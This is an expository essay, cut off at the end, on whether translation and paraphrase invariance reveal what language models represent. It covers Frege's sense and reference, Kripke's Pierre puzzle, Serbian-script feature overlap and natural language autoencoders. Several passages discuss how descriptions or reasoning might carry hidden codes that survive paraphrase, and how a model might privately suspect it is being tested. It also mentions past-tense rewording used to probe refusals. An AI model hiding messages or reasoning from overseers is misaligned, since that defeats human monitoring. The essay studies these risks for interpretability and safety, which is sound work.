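Replacing a name with another name for the same object can also change a sentence's meaning, as the logician Gottlob Frege argued. Ancient astronomers called a bright object in the evening sky Hesperus and a bright object in the morning sky Phosphorus. Both are the planet Venus. "Hesperus is Hesperus" is trivial, but "Hesperus is Phosphorus" was a discovery. Frege concluded that a name has not only a reference but also a sense, which is the way it presents the object, such as "the first planet visible in the evening".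 Sense matters in reports of belief, because it can be true that Hammurabi believed Hesperus was a planet and false that he believed Phosphorus was.

"Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name Venus, so replacing one with the other keeps the reference of a text but changes its sense. If a model labels "Hesperus is visible in the evening" as true with more confidence than "Phosphorus is visible in the evening", the likely explanation is a gap in its knowledge of astronomy, and it may still have a good concept of a planet.

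Replacing a word with its synonym can seem to change whether a belief report is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Applications of the Logistic Method* describes a puzzle by Benson Mates about the words "lawyer" and "attorney". Nobody doubts that whoever believes that lawyers are wealthy believes that lawyers are wealthy. If the second "lawyers" in that sentence is replaced with "attorneys", the sentence seems to become false, because some philosophers do doubt that whoever believes that lawyers are wealthy believes that attorneys are wealthy.

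Church answered Mates's puzzle with another translation, using the synonyms "fortnight" and "period of fourteen days", for which German has only one expression. Two English sentences that differ only in these synonyms become the same sentence in German, so they cannot differ in truth. Anyone who thinks otherwise, he argued, is in doubt about English words. Tyler Burge objected that competent speakers know that the word "attorney" applies to someone exactly when that person is an attorney, so a doubt about the word amounts to a doubt about attorneys. The encyclopedia rejects the objection because this step requires knowing what "attorney" means. Mates's puzzle remains a good reason not to test synonyms on sentences about what someone thinks, says or doubts.

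#### Pierre and London

Saul Kripke's "A Puzzle About Belief" (1979) raises the same difficulty with translation. Pierre grows up in France, speaks only French, and hears that London is attractive. He sincerely says *Londres est jolie* ("London is pretty"). Later he moves to an unattractive part of London and learns English from the people around him, without translating from French. He then says, just as sincerely, "London is not pretty". He does not realise that *Londres* and London are the same city, and he has not changed his mind about *Londres*.

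In *Kripke's puzzle about belief*, Sider derives a contradiction from two ordinary principles. The disquotation principle links what people sincerely assent to with what they believe. The translation principle holds that if a sentence expresses a truth in one language, its translation into another language also expresses a truth. Pierre assents to *Londres est jolie*, so the French sentence *Pierre croit que Londres est jolie* is true, and by translation Pierre believes that London is pretty. But he does not assent to the English "London is pretty", so by disquotation in English he does not believe it. Kripke concluded that each possible account of Pierre's beliefs seems to be "either plainly false or downright contradictory" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Twin Cities*, 2010).

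*Translating Utterances, Reporting Beliefs* argues that people express their beliefs only roughly, so someone who translates Pierre's French remark as "London is pretty" need not report his belief in those words. A better report might be that he believes London is pretty in the parts he has seen in pictures. This removes the contradiction, but premise 1 still faces a problem. If *Londres est jolie* and "London is pretty" mean the same, then a rational person who speaks both languages well has failed a test of translation invariance; otherwise, a standard translation has changed the meaning.

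Pierre has the concepts of a city and of being pretty, but he doesn't know that two names belong to the same city. A language model could be in his position if it had learned about a minor politician from English and Ukrainian texts that spell the name quite differently. A tester can check for this by asking the model whether the two names refer to the same person. If it answers yes but still gives conflicting answers about the politician, a failure to connect the names doesn't explain the conflict.

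#### The norm of equal confidence

Recent work on uncertainty in language models appears to demand what Pierre fails to deliver. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, define confidence on groups of equivalent phrasings. Write $[x]$ for all the prompts that mean the same as $x$, and $[y]$ for all the ways of writing answer $y$. Then confidence is

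$$c([x],[y]) = P\big(\text{the correct answer to } [x] \text{ is } [y]\big)$$

Two paraphrases of a question belong to the same group, so by definition they receive the same confidence. Any estimate $\hat{c}$ of a model's confidence should therefore satisfy $\hat{c}(x,y)=\hat{c}(x',y)$ whenever $x$ and $x'$ are equivalent. Matta and colleagues present this as a standard for judging models, without assuming that a model has beliefs of this kind.

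The usual justification for the norm treats confidence as a fair price for a bet. Suppose Pierre will pay 90p for a ticket worth £1 if *Londres est jolie* is true, and will sell for 10p a ticket worth £1 if "London is pretty" is true. Someone who knows that Londres is London can make both trades and gain 80p from him, whether or not London is pretty. Pierre is certain to lose money, but he can't discover this by reasoning alone, because he would need to learn that the two names refer to the same city. The norm is reasonable for phrasings that an agent can recognise as equivalent. A competent reader can recognise most rewordings as equivalent, but not every pair of names for the same thing.

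Matta and colleagues tested the norm on a Qwen reasoning model with 1,500 facts, each phrased in two ways. They sampled 16 answers per phrasing and used the share that agreed as the model's confidence. Confidence differed between the two phrasings by 0.163 on average. Chance could explain much of this apparent violation, because two batches of 16 answers to the same prompt will differ by about 0.14 on average if a model gives its main answer half the time. The researchers also attribute the result to sampling each prompt separately. When they instead asked the model to state its confidence, the difference was only 0.025, because it gave nearly full confidence for almost everything.

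Their measure also compares the model's confidence in its top answer under each phrasing without checking that the answers match. A model that was 90 per cent sure of "Paris" under one phrasing and 90 per cent sure of "Lyon" under the other would score zero, the best possible score.

### Ranking the changes

A researcher has to choose which changes of wording to use, and some are much more likely than others to alter the meaning. The table lists common ones from least to most likely to do so in ordinary prose. This order is a rule of thumb, since a careful translation can preserve meaning better than a poorly chosen synonym.

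| Change | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Transliteration | Serbian *laž* ("lie") to *лаж* | Very little, if each letter has a fixed counterpart |
| Notation | "n mod 2" to "n % 2" | The new symbol has another use, here "per cent" |
| Synonym | "lawyer" to "attorney" | The words differ in some contexts, such as belief reports |
| Active to passive | "Everyone here speaks two languages" to "Two languages are spoken by everyone here" | The second version suggests the same two languages for everyone |
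| Paraphrase | "He lied to her" to "He told her an untruth" | An untruth can be an honest mistake |
| Translation | "He lied" to Finnish *Hän valehteli* | The translation no longer shows whether the liar is a man |
| Tense or register | "How do I pick this lock?" to "How did burglars pick locks?" | The second question asks for something else |

Transliteration can be fully reversible. People write Serbian in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed mapping converts one into the other without loss. Karne chose Serbian for this reason, and found that changing the script altered a model's active features less than changing the wording or the language did. Few languages allow such a clean comparison. When a language is rarely written in Latin letters, romanising a text keeps its meaning but makes it look unnatural, and a model may respond to that.

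Tense and register come last because changing them often changes what the writer is asking for or how the writer relates to the reader. A question about burglars in the past can be read as a request for history. Safety researchers use the past tense to test whether refusals generalize, but a model that refuses one version of a request and answers the other may be responding to a real difference between them. Whether the difference is real depends on what information each answer would contain.

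Mathematics allows a stricter ranking, because logic can establish that two statements are equivalent. Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, start from 103 theorems that the proof checker Lean has verified, and reword them in eight ways. They sort these eight families of rewording into three tiers by the strength of the guarantee that the meaning survives:

- A named rule of proof covers four families. They are changes of notation ("n mod n" to "n % n"), changes of order ("√x ≥ 0" to "0 ≤ √x"), unpacking a definition ("prime" to "two divisors") and restating a theorem in an equivalent mathematical form.
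- Three families are safe only in some contexts: replacing a word with a synonym, rephrasing a quantifier such as "every", and switching from active to passive.
- Rewording a logical connective, as in "iff" (if and only if) to "exactly when", has no formal guarantee, and people have to check the result.

The top tier's guarantee is limited in two ways. First, Lean verified the original theorems but none of the 657 rewordings, for which Thomas and Thomas relied on algebra software, fixed templates and expert review. Second, logical equivalence ignores Frege's distinction between sense and reference. Church pointed out that a correct definition can still be informative, as when someone who already knows what a brother is learns that a brother is a male sibling. A student might likewise recognise 7 as prime but hesitate over whether it has exactly two divisors. Replacing "prime" with its definition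 doesn't change whether a theorem is true, but it may make the question harder, so a model that then fails has not necessarily responded to surface form alone.

### How often the rewordings are right

Researchers now commonly have a language model write the paraphrases, so premise 1 depends partly on how well the model does this. Thomas and Thomas audited 15 rewordings of connectives GPT-4o had produced for their own dataset, and 47 per cent were wrong. A typical error was to claim too much, such as changing "if a number is divisible by 4, then it is even", which is true, to "a number is even exactly when it is divisible by 4", which is false because 6 is even but not divisible by 4. They also found wrong paraphrases in 4 of the 129 groups of questions in MathCheck, a published test of mathematical reasoning. Removing these four groups moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth.

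Thomas and Thomas flagged any rewording that most models (at least six of nine) failed after passing the original. This check is easy to run and clearly finds real errors. But models can also fail a good paraphrase because they share a weakness, and an automatic version of the check would delete the questions that revealed it. Thomas and Thomas guard against this by requiring a person to approve each repair.

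Small error rates in rewording matter more when a test requires success on every version of a question. Suppose each question has six rewordings, and each rewording has an independent 95 per cent chance of keeping the meaning. All six will keep the meaning for only about 74 per cent of the questions ($0.95^6 \approx 0.74$). A model that understood everything could therefore appear inconsistent on about a quarter of the questions.

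Outside mathematics, the best check is to ask native speakers. For the Serbian study of June 2026, Karne had Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrase 300 English sentences and translate the paraphrases into Russian and Serbian. Two native speakers of each language then judged whether each paraphrase kept the original meaning and read naturally, and corrected any that didn't. They accepted 96.0 per cent of the English paraphrases without changes, 90.7 per cent of the Russian and 70.7 per cent of the Serbian.

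Some of the Serbian paraphrases in that 29 per cent were merely awkward rather than wrong in meaning, and the typical correction changed only one to three words. The Serbian judges also agreed with each other less, scoring 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.87 for the Russian judges and 1 for the English. Still, all of these paraphrases had already passed an automatic filter for similarity of meaning, so such a filter cannot replace a human reader.

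The Russian and Serbian versions had also been through more steps. A Serbian judge compared a professional translation of the original English sentence with a machine translation of its paraphrase, so meaning could be lost in the paraphrasing or in either translation. Church's argument does not account for such a chain of approximate matches. If paraphrases are also worse in languages with less training text, models will seem less invariant in those languages even when their internal states are equally good. This bias seems to have done little harm in Karne's study, since the results were much the same for the corrected paraphrases as for those the judges had accepted unchanged.

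## Invariance without discrimination

Premise 3 requires a model's state or behaviour to change when the meaning of the text changes. Without this premise, a feature that always has the same value would count as representing deception, since it passes every translation test.

A comparison between two texts can come out in four ways:

| | Response stays the same | Response changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Same meaning** | Invariance | Oversensitivity to surface form |
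| **Different meaning** | Excessive invariance | Discrimination |

Translation and paraphrase tests use pairs of texts with the same meaning, so they fill in only the top row. The bottom row needs pairs that differ in meaning, ideally near-miss controls, whose wording is almost the same. Researchers who study probes for truth can make such pairs by adding "not" to a statement.

In a hypothetical example, a researcher tests four features on 100 pairs of paraphrases and on 100 pairs in which the second text is a near-miss for the first.

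| Feature | Same response to paraphrases | Different response to near-misses |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck at one value | 100% | 0% |
| Responds to the topic | 95% | 5% |
| Responds to deception | 90% | 85% |
| Switches on and off at random | 50% | 50% |

The deception feature ranks third on invariance alone. Pooling the two tests can also mislead if paraphrases greatly outnumber near-misses. With 90 paraphrase pairs and 10 near-miss pairs, the stuck feature would respond correctly to 90 per cent of the pairs and the deception feature to 89.5 per cent.

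Adding the two rates gives a fairer comparison. If near-misses and paraphrases alter the wording by a similar amount, a feature that ignores the difference in meaning should change about as often on both, so its two rates should add up to about 100. The deception feature's rates add up to 175.

### Image classifiers that ignored too much

Researchers found excessive invariance in image classifiers in 2018 and 2019. Most work on classifier errors had concerned oversensitivity, in which a change too small for a person to notice changes the classifier's answer. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed that networks also make the opposite error. In almost any image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they could change the content that determined the right answer without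 changing the network's hidden activations. They attributed this partly to the standard training objective, which a network can satisfy by using a few sufficient cues and ignoring the rest.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that a common remedy for oversensitivity can make excessive invariance worse. The remedy trains a classifier to give the same answer for every image within a set distance of a training image. But some images within that distance show something else, much as a few pen strokes can turn a 3 into an 8, and for those images the training rewards the wrong answer. Classifiers trained this way missed such changes more often than classifiers trained without the remedy. The same could happen to a language model trained to give the same answer to every rewording of a question, since some rewordings change what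 the question means.

### Describing activations in English

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026 to describe activations in words, are a good test case because researchers have checked them for both invariance and discrimination. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model under study:

1. They record an activation, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.
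2. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the activation in the place where it would normally receive a token, and writes a description of four or five short passages.
3. The other copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one under study. It reads the description and produces a list of numbers.
4. Training adjusts both copies to bring this list closer to the original activation.

They score the result by the fraction of variance explained,

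$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|\mathbf{h}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}\|^2}$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the original activation, $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation. A perfect reconstructor scores 1, and one that ignores the description and always produces the average scores 0. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

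This objective doesn't require the description to be readable or true. Because the two copies train together, they could develop a private code in which the choice between "big" and "large", or the order of the passages, carries information that no human reader would notice. In some early runs, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by training both copies on summaries written by Claude, then penalise the verbalizer for drifting from that style. This keeps the descriptions fluent, but they could still contain a code.

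To look for a code, the researchers rewrote the descriptions and measured the effect on the FVE. Shuffling the bullet points, paraphrasing the text and translating it into French each caused only a small drop, which did not grow during training. The FVE fell substantially when they removed contradictory claims to make the text more coherent, and when they shortened it to two or three sentences. Both changes remove information, so the researchers expected these drops and do not count them as clear evidence of a code.

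Translating the descriptions into French would destroy a code based on particular words, and shuffling the passages would destroy one based on their order, so the small drops are good evidence against both. The FVE also guards against a reconstructor that always gives the same output, which would pass every rewrite test but score 0. However, a reconstructor could score well by using only a description's broad topic.

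Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found signs of this in a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect reconstruction, the original descriptions scored 0.84. Paraphrasing them kept 89 per cent of that score, substituting synonyms 83 per cent, shuffling all the words 37 per cent, and masking the content words 4 per cent. Dingeto then replaced 1,517 specific claims in the descriptions with false alternatives, and only about 2 per cent of these changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The true share is probably higher, because the method often misses information that the activation is known to contain, but most of the score evidently comes from the gist of the descriptions.

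### True descriptions against false ones

Denamganaï measured invariance and discrimination on one released version of the same kind of autoencoder, using conversations between people and chatbots. The reconstructor stood in for human readers, because a study of this size with people was impractical. It turned each candidate description into an activation, and the candidate whose activation was closest in direction to the real one counted as its choice.

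The invariance result comes from 60 conversations. Another model rewrote each description without changing its claims, and Denamganaï measured how far this moved the reconstruction. The median rewrite moved it by 2.1 per cent of the distance to a different activation's description, while shuffling the words moved it by 15.2 per cent. The reconstructor therefore does not typically depend on the verbalizer's exact vocabulary, though it does use word order. However, 5 per cent of the rewrites moved the reconstruction by more than a quarter of the distance to a different activation's description, and reading them does not explain why. The rewriting model also belongs to the same Qwen family as the autoencoder, so the two may share habits that an unrelated writer would not.

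To test discrimination, Denamganaï first compared the description of the right activation in each of 40 conversations with eight descriptions from other conversations. The right description won all 320 comparisons. The descriptions are specific enough to tell one conversation from another, but a rough summary of the topic would be enough for that, so the result is only weak evidence that the details are right.

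The harder comparison used rivals that differed from the original description in a single claim. In one conversation, the rival replaced "trademark" with "copyright". According to a separate judge model, only 48 per cent of the attempted rivals changed the meaning, and Denamganaï kept only those. The 60.2 per cent success rate mentioned earlier comes from this test, which covered 35 conversations (guessing would give 50 per cent). The standard error was 6.7 percentage points and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 47 to 73, so the result is compatible with either guessing or a modest ability to tell true from false. Some ability seems likely, because the original beat versions with one randomly swapped word only 48 to 51 per cent of the time.

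On average, changing one claim to make it false increased the reconstruction's error by 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees. The increase from paraphrasing was about thirty times larger, partly because the paraphrases changed more words. A reconstructor can therefore look invariant to paraphrase when its errors are compared with the differences between unrelated conversations, yet still be far more sensitive to rewording than to a false claim.

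Denamganaï's experiment could make discrimination look worse than it is, because it treats the verbalizer's own description as the true one, and these descriptions contain many errors. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, trained their own autoencoder on Qwen2.5-7B and had Claude judge its claims against the text. Only 7.6 per cent were plausible. If the claim altered in Denamganaï's rival description was already false, the rival is no less true than the original, and even a perfect reader could only guess. If only a fifth of the altered claims were originally true, a perfect reader would score 60 per cent. Errors in the descriptions are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Changing one token turned the reconstruction by only 1.6 degrees when it was already 22 degrees off target, and a change that small is easily lost whether or not the original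 claim was true.

The surrogate reader has an unfair advantage over a person because it compares each description with the real activation, which a person would never see. But a person with the conversation could check whether it was about trademarks. Claims about what a model intends or suspects are harder to check, and Denamganaï did not test any. The figure of 60.2 per cent is best read as a warning about details in one released autoencoder, and it may not hold for larger ones. According to figures from Anthropic that Zhang and Turner cite, the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 was right about themes 64 per cent of the time and about details 24 per cent.

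Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training objective should lead us to expect this. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both pick out Texas, but only the first explains why a model would represent Texas when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The reconstructor needs a description that identifies the activation. Whether the description is right about what the activation does affects the score only when the wording happens to change the reconstruction.

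This matters most where a description is the main evidence. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a safety test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code. In 16 per cent of cases, the descriptions showed signs that Claude suspected a test, although it never wrote that it did. In ordinary use of Claude.ai, the figure was below 1 per cent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the figure also tended to fall when they made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing an artificial-looking prompt would produce the same pattern. "The model believes it is being tested" and "the prompt looks artificial" are near-misses of each other, and making a prompt more realistic changes both.

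Changes to the training may help. Denamganaï proposes rewarding descriptions that let a reader reject false rivals. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), Lek, Xia and colleagues changed the reward so that a description has to distinguish between whole distributions of possible activations. In three families of open models, this limited the growth of unsupported details without making the descriptions less useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Bazzani and Mossing also reduced the number of false claims, but found that long training can make the descriptions worse for some auditing tasks.

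### Codes that survive paraphrase

A description could pass every paraphrase test and still not mean what it appears to mean, if it is written in a code that works on meanings instead of words. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* for the reasoning that models write out before they answer. They give the example of a model for which "good" secretly means "bad". Paraphrasing "good" as "excellent", or translating it as *bon*, leaves such a code intact.

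Sheffield and colleagues reply that a model is unlikely to develop such a sophisticated code by chance. To survive any paraphrase, the swap would have to cover "excellent", "well done" and every other expression of approval, and fit whatever else the text says about successes and mistakes. This is a strong argument against a complete second reading of English, but a weaker one against simple codes. For instance, a verbalizer could mention the weather whenever the user seems hostile, and that signal would survive translation into French. They also point out that someone could deliberately train a small model to hide arbitrary data in English text so that it survives paraphrase.

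Simple codes can arise unintentionally. Dingeto trained small models on stories built from a template, so each story's correct name, place and object were known. In one story Mia was in a forest with a compass, but the description put her at a market with a mirror. Changing "market" or "mirror" made the reconstruction worse, so the reconstructor was relying on false words. Codes like this appeared in all five runs with standard training. A reconstructor trained separately mostly ignored the coded words, which suggests that they were a convention between the original pair. A paraphrase that kept Mia at the market would not have exposed the code. However, the templates allowed at most 20 options for each detail, and a code is much easier to find among so few options than in ordinary English.

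Zhang and Turner came closer to ordinary English by starting an autoencoder's training on descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. After training, 99.3 per cent of the claims in its descriptions were still implausible, yet it reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal autoencoder. The descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that part of the text matters most for reconstruction, which may explain the score without any code. Alternatively, the false claims may have served as a code, varying with the text in a pattern the reconstructor had learned to read.

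Interventions can test for such codes where paraphrases cannot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with a system prompt indicating that even numbers would be rewarded. Claude nearly always gave an even number. They then changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description of one activation, ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to Claude's activations. Claude gave odd numbers much more often. If "rewarded" had been a code for "penalised", the edit should have pushed Claude the other way. The setting is artificial, and Claude's answers were sensitive to small details of the prompt, but the experiment directly tests what a word in the description means.

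## Overlap of internal features across languages and scripts

Premise 2 requires a model's state to stay the same, to a stated degree, when only the surface form changes. For features, researchers usually state the degree as a Jaccard overlap. They run two texts through the model, list the features active on each, and divide the number on both lists by the number on either. For two sets of active features $A$ and $B$,

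$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The result is 0 if the texts share no features and 1 if their lists are identical. Suppose an English sentence and its Finnish translation activate 15 features each. If they share 8, there are 22 different features in all (15 + 15 − 8), and the overlap is 8/22, or 0.36. If they share 3, the overlap is 3/27, or 0.11. The scale is strict, since two sentences that share two-thirds of their features score only 0.5.

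Whether an overlap of 0.36 is high depends on how much unrelated texts overlap. Two texts with 15 features each, drawn at random from a dictionary of 16,384, would share a feature only about once in 70 comparisons. Real texts share far more, whatever they are about, because some features respond to full stops, to the style of news reports or to a token's position. The overlap also varies with language and script. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, found that unrelated sentences overlapped by 0.28 when both were in Serbian but in different scripts, and by 0.19 when one was in Serbian and the other in English. A fair baseline therefore uses unrelated texts in the same pair of languages and scripts as the translations.

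Jaccard overlap ignores how strongly each feature is active, and it gives a feature for deception the same weight as a feature for commas. A high score means that a large share of the active features stayed the same when the surface form changed, but it doesn't show whether the features for a particular concept were among them.

### Paragraphs in English, French and Chinese

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic published on its Transformer Circuits Thread in March 2025, includes a measurement of this kind. The researchers had Claude translate paragraphs on a range of topics into French and Chinese. They recorded every feature that was active anywhere in each version, then computed the overlap for each pair of languages at each layer. As a baseline, they used unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. The features came from a cross-layer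 transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to predict what the layers compute instead of reconstructing their activations.

Overlap was lowest in the first and last layers and highest in the middle, as one would expect if the first layers assemble tokens into words and the last ones choose tokens in a particular language. Claude 3.5 Haiku also had more overlap than a smaller model, with more than twice the proportion of shared features according to Anthropic. The increase was especially large for English with Chinese and French with Chinese. English and French spell many words alike ("information", "nation"), so some of their overlap could come from shared tokens, but that explanation hardly applies to Chinese.

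Counting a feature as active if it responds anywhere in a paragraph can inflate the overlap between long paragraphs. A feature that is active at random on one token in a hundred has an 18 per cent chance of appearing somewhere in a 20-token sentence and an 87 per cent chance in a 200-token paragraph. Two paragraphs of that length will probably share it, whatever they mean.

Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, returned to the measurement that September because overlap rose with the length of the text. Stray activity of this sort could have been inflating the scores, or the model could have been building a fuller representation as it read. To separate these explanations, they compared only the first sentences of paired English and French paragraphs, and then only the last sentences. Last sentences are not longer on average, so stray activity should affect both equally. The last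 sentences overlapped more than the first ones in paired paragraphs, but less in unrelated paragraphs.

Both results favour the second explanation, and the fall in the baseline is also evidence against the features merely tracking position in the text. Jermyn and Gurnee present this finding as preliminary, and it leaves open what the fuller representation contains. By the last sentence of a paragraph about volcanoes, the model has processed enough text to identify the topic, which alone would raise overlap with the French version and lower overlap with a paragraph about tax. Stray activity may also still contribute to the original scores, since the test shows only that something else contributes to the rise.

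The layer pattern has support from quite different models. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on mixtures of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese in which English made up between 20 and 90 per cent of the text. They trained the transcoders on equal amounts of each language, since a dictionary built mostly from English might describe English more finely than the rest. Then they scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages. If $p_l$ is the share of the feature's active texts that are in language $l$, the score is

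$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l$$

A feature active in only one language scores 0, one split evenly between two languages scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores 1. In the 12-layer models, scores were highest in the middle layers for every mixture, and also in a model trained without any English. A four-layer model did not show this pattern, so middle layers may specialise only when there are enough layers on either side of them.

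This score does not compare translations of the same text, and even a feature for commas would score close to 1. Harrasse and colleagues therefore show only that the middle layers are the least tied to any one language. Connecting that result with content still requires Anthropic's comparison with unrelated paragraphs.

### One language in two scripts

Translation changes words, grammar and often script at once. Serbian has two interchangeable alphabets, so a researcher can change only the script. Apart from things like punctuation, the two versions of a sentence become different tokens in a model's input.

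Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic script, and Karne used this in March 2026 to compare a model's features across scripts. The test had 30 sets of short sentences, each consisting of an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Google Translate produced the Serbian, and another model checked it. Karne ran the sentences through five sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion weights, and compared the features active at the last token. Averaged over all five models, the overlap was 0.58 for the same sentence in the two scripts, 0.47 for a sentence and its paraphrase in the other script, and 0.28 for unrelated sentences in different scripts.

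These averages combine small and large models, whose overlap differs greatly. The table gives the overlap with a Serbian sentence for each model size, averaged over both directions between the scripts.

| Compared with | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same sentence, other script | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| A paraphrase, same script | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
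| A paraphrase, other script | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| An unrelated sentence, other script | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

In the smallest model, a sentence is only slightly more similar to its own transliteration than to an unrelated sentence, while in the largest model the difference in similarity is 0.44. Karne's main comparison, that changing the script matters less than changing the wording, also holds only in models with at least 4 billion weights. In the 270-million-weight model, changing the script matters more.

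A second study, in June 2026, used 300 professionally translated sentences from news, children's textbooks and travel guides, and covered every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model. Karne added Russian, which made it possible to change the language while keeping the Cyrillic script. The right-hand column below converts each overlap into a rough number of shared features, assuming 22 active features per text, about the average at one middle layer.

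| What differs | Texts compared | Overlap | Shared features out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Latin and in Cyrillic | 0.73 | 19 |
| Wording | English and an English paraphrase | 0.63 | 17 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | 15 |
| All three | English and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 12 |
| All three, and the meaning | English and an unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 5 |

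An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase share about 12 features, while two unrelated sentences share about 5. The overlap peaks at 0.57, or about 16 features, in the lower-middle layers. Anthropic found a similar peak in the middle layers of a different model, using a different type of dictionary and counting features over whole paragraphs. The peak is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of one method.

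The overlap values are much less stable than their order. Changing only the script in this 27-billion-parameter model gave an overlap of 0.65 in March and 0.73 in June, with different sentences and different SAEs. In Llama-3.1-8B, it gave 0.48. A dictionary sixteen times larger lowered all the overlaps. The order of the comparisons stayed the same in these checks, so it is safe to say that script matters less than language in these larger models, but a claim that "features are 73 per cent script-invariant" would be meaningless without the model, sentences and SAE used. The overlap between languages is probably higher than it would be for unrelated languages, because Serbian and Russian are related and have many similar words.

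#### Are these memorised pairs?

Many Serbian websites publish the same page in both scripts, so a model might have learned from them that two particular strings go together without learning a shared concept. Karne offers the comparisons that change both script and wording as evidence against this. A Latin sentence and a Cyrillic paraphrase of it are unlikely to have appeared side by side in the training data, yet their overlap in the March study was 0.47, well above the baseline of 0.28.

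Memorisation could also explain this result, so it is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the model had memorised that a Latin sentence and its Cyrillic copy belong together, and so activated the same features for both. The Cyrillic paraphrase would still share features with the Cyrillic original, as paraphrases do, and would therefore share them with the Latin original too. The overlap would then be close to that of a paraphrase in the same script, which is what the largest model shows (0.47 across scripts, 0.50 within the same script).

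A better argument is that Google Translate produced the Serbian for the March study, so few of those sentences can have been in the training data in either script. The model is therefore unlikely to have memorised pairs of whole sentences, but it could still have learned pairs of words. If its early layers convert *лаж* into *laž* ("lie"), all later features will be invariant to script, including those that have nothing to do with meaning. The comparison between English and Russian is harder to explain this way, because converting letters cannot turn "lie" into the Russian *ложь*.

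Some cues remain even there, because Karne's instructions for writing the paraphrases required names and numbers to stay the same, while the unrelated sentences have different ones. A feature for Ronald Reagan would therefore raise the overlap between an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase without raising the baseline. A feature for a topic such as air travel would do the same. Neither study includes near-miss controls, such as pairing a sentence about a committee that approved a budget with one about a committee that rejected it. The gap between 0.39 and 0.13 is good evidence that the model carries some information about content across languages, but much of that information could be about the topic.

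### When a labelled feature misses the concept

Overlap describes whole lists of features, but people inspecting a model generally look at one feature at a time and trust its label. The other half of the June study tests whether those labels deserve that trust. It uses the features mentioned earlier, which Karne selected on English and Russian. Their automatic labels, taken from the public feature directory Neuronpedia, described content, such as "Olympic athletes" or "diseases and conditions". Karne counted how often each feature was inactive on other versions of the same sentence. The table gives these miss rates at four of the model's 62 layers.

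| Version of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 31 | Layer 40 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 9.2% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 13.7% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 20.8% | 20.4% | 22.2% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic script | 21.3% | 22.6% | 25.9% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features failed to activate on Serbian about four times as often as on reworded English (30.1 per cent of the time, averaged over the two scripts, against 7.3 per cent). They failed 1.35 times as often on Cyrillic as on Latin, although the two versions differ only in their letters. At layer 16, the failure rates for the two scripts were nearly equal. The features were inactive on unrelated sentences 77 to 96 per cent of the time, so even in Serbian Cyrillic they respond to something about the content.

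The fourfold figure is the least favourable comparison, because the selection favoured English paraphrases. It favoured Russian similarly, and Serbian misses were only about twice as common as Russian ones. The comparison between scripts is less affected by the selection, since Cyrillic did worse even though selecting on Russian should, if anything, have favoured it.

Karne suggests that features work best on the forms a model has seen most often. In a large public crawl, English is the main language of 40 to 45 per cent of web pages, Russian of 6 to 7 per cent, and Serbian of less than 0.3 per cent. One estimate puts about 70 per cent of Serbian web text in Latin script. The miss rates rise as these shares fall. With only four data points, the match could be a coincidence, and Russian and Serbian differ from English in other ways, but results from a smaller model, the 1-billion-parameter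 version of Gemma 3, also fit. At the deepest layer tested, its features missed 54 per cent of the Serbian sentences and 6 per cent of the English paraphrases.

#### What was missing from the missed sentences

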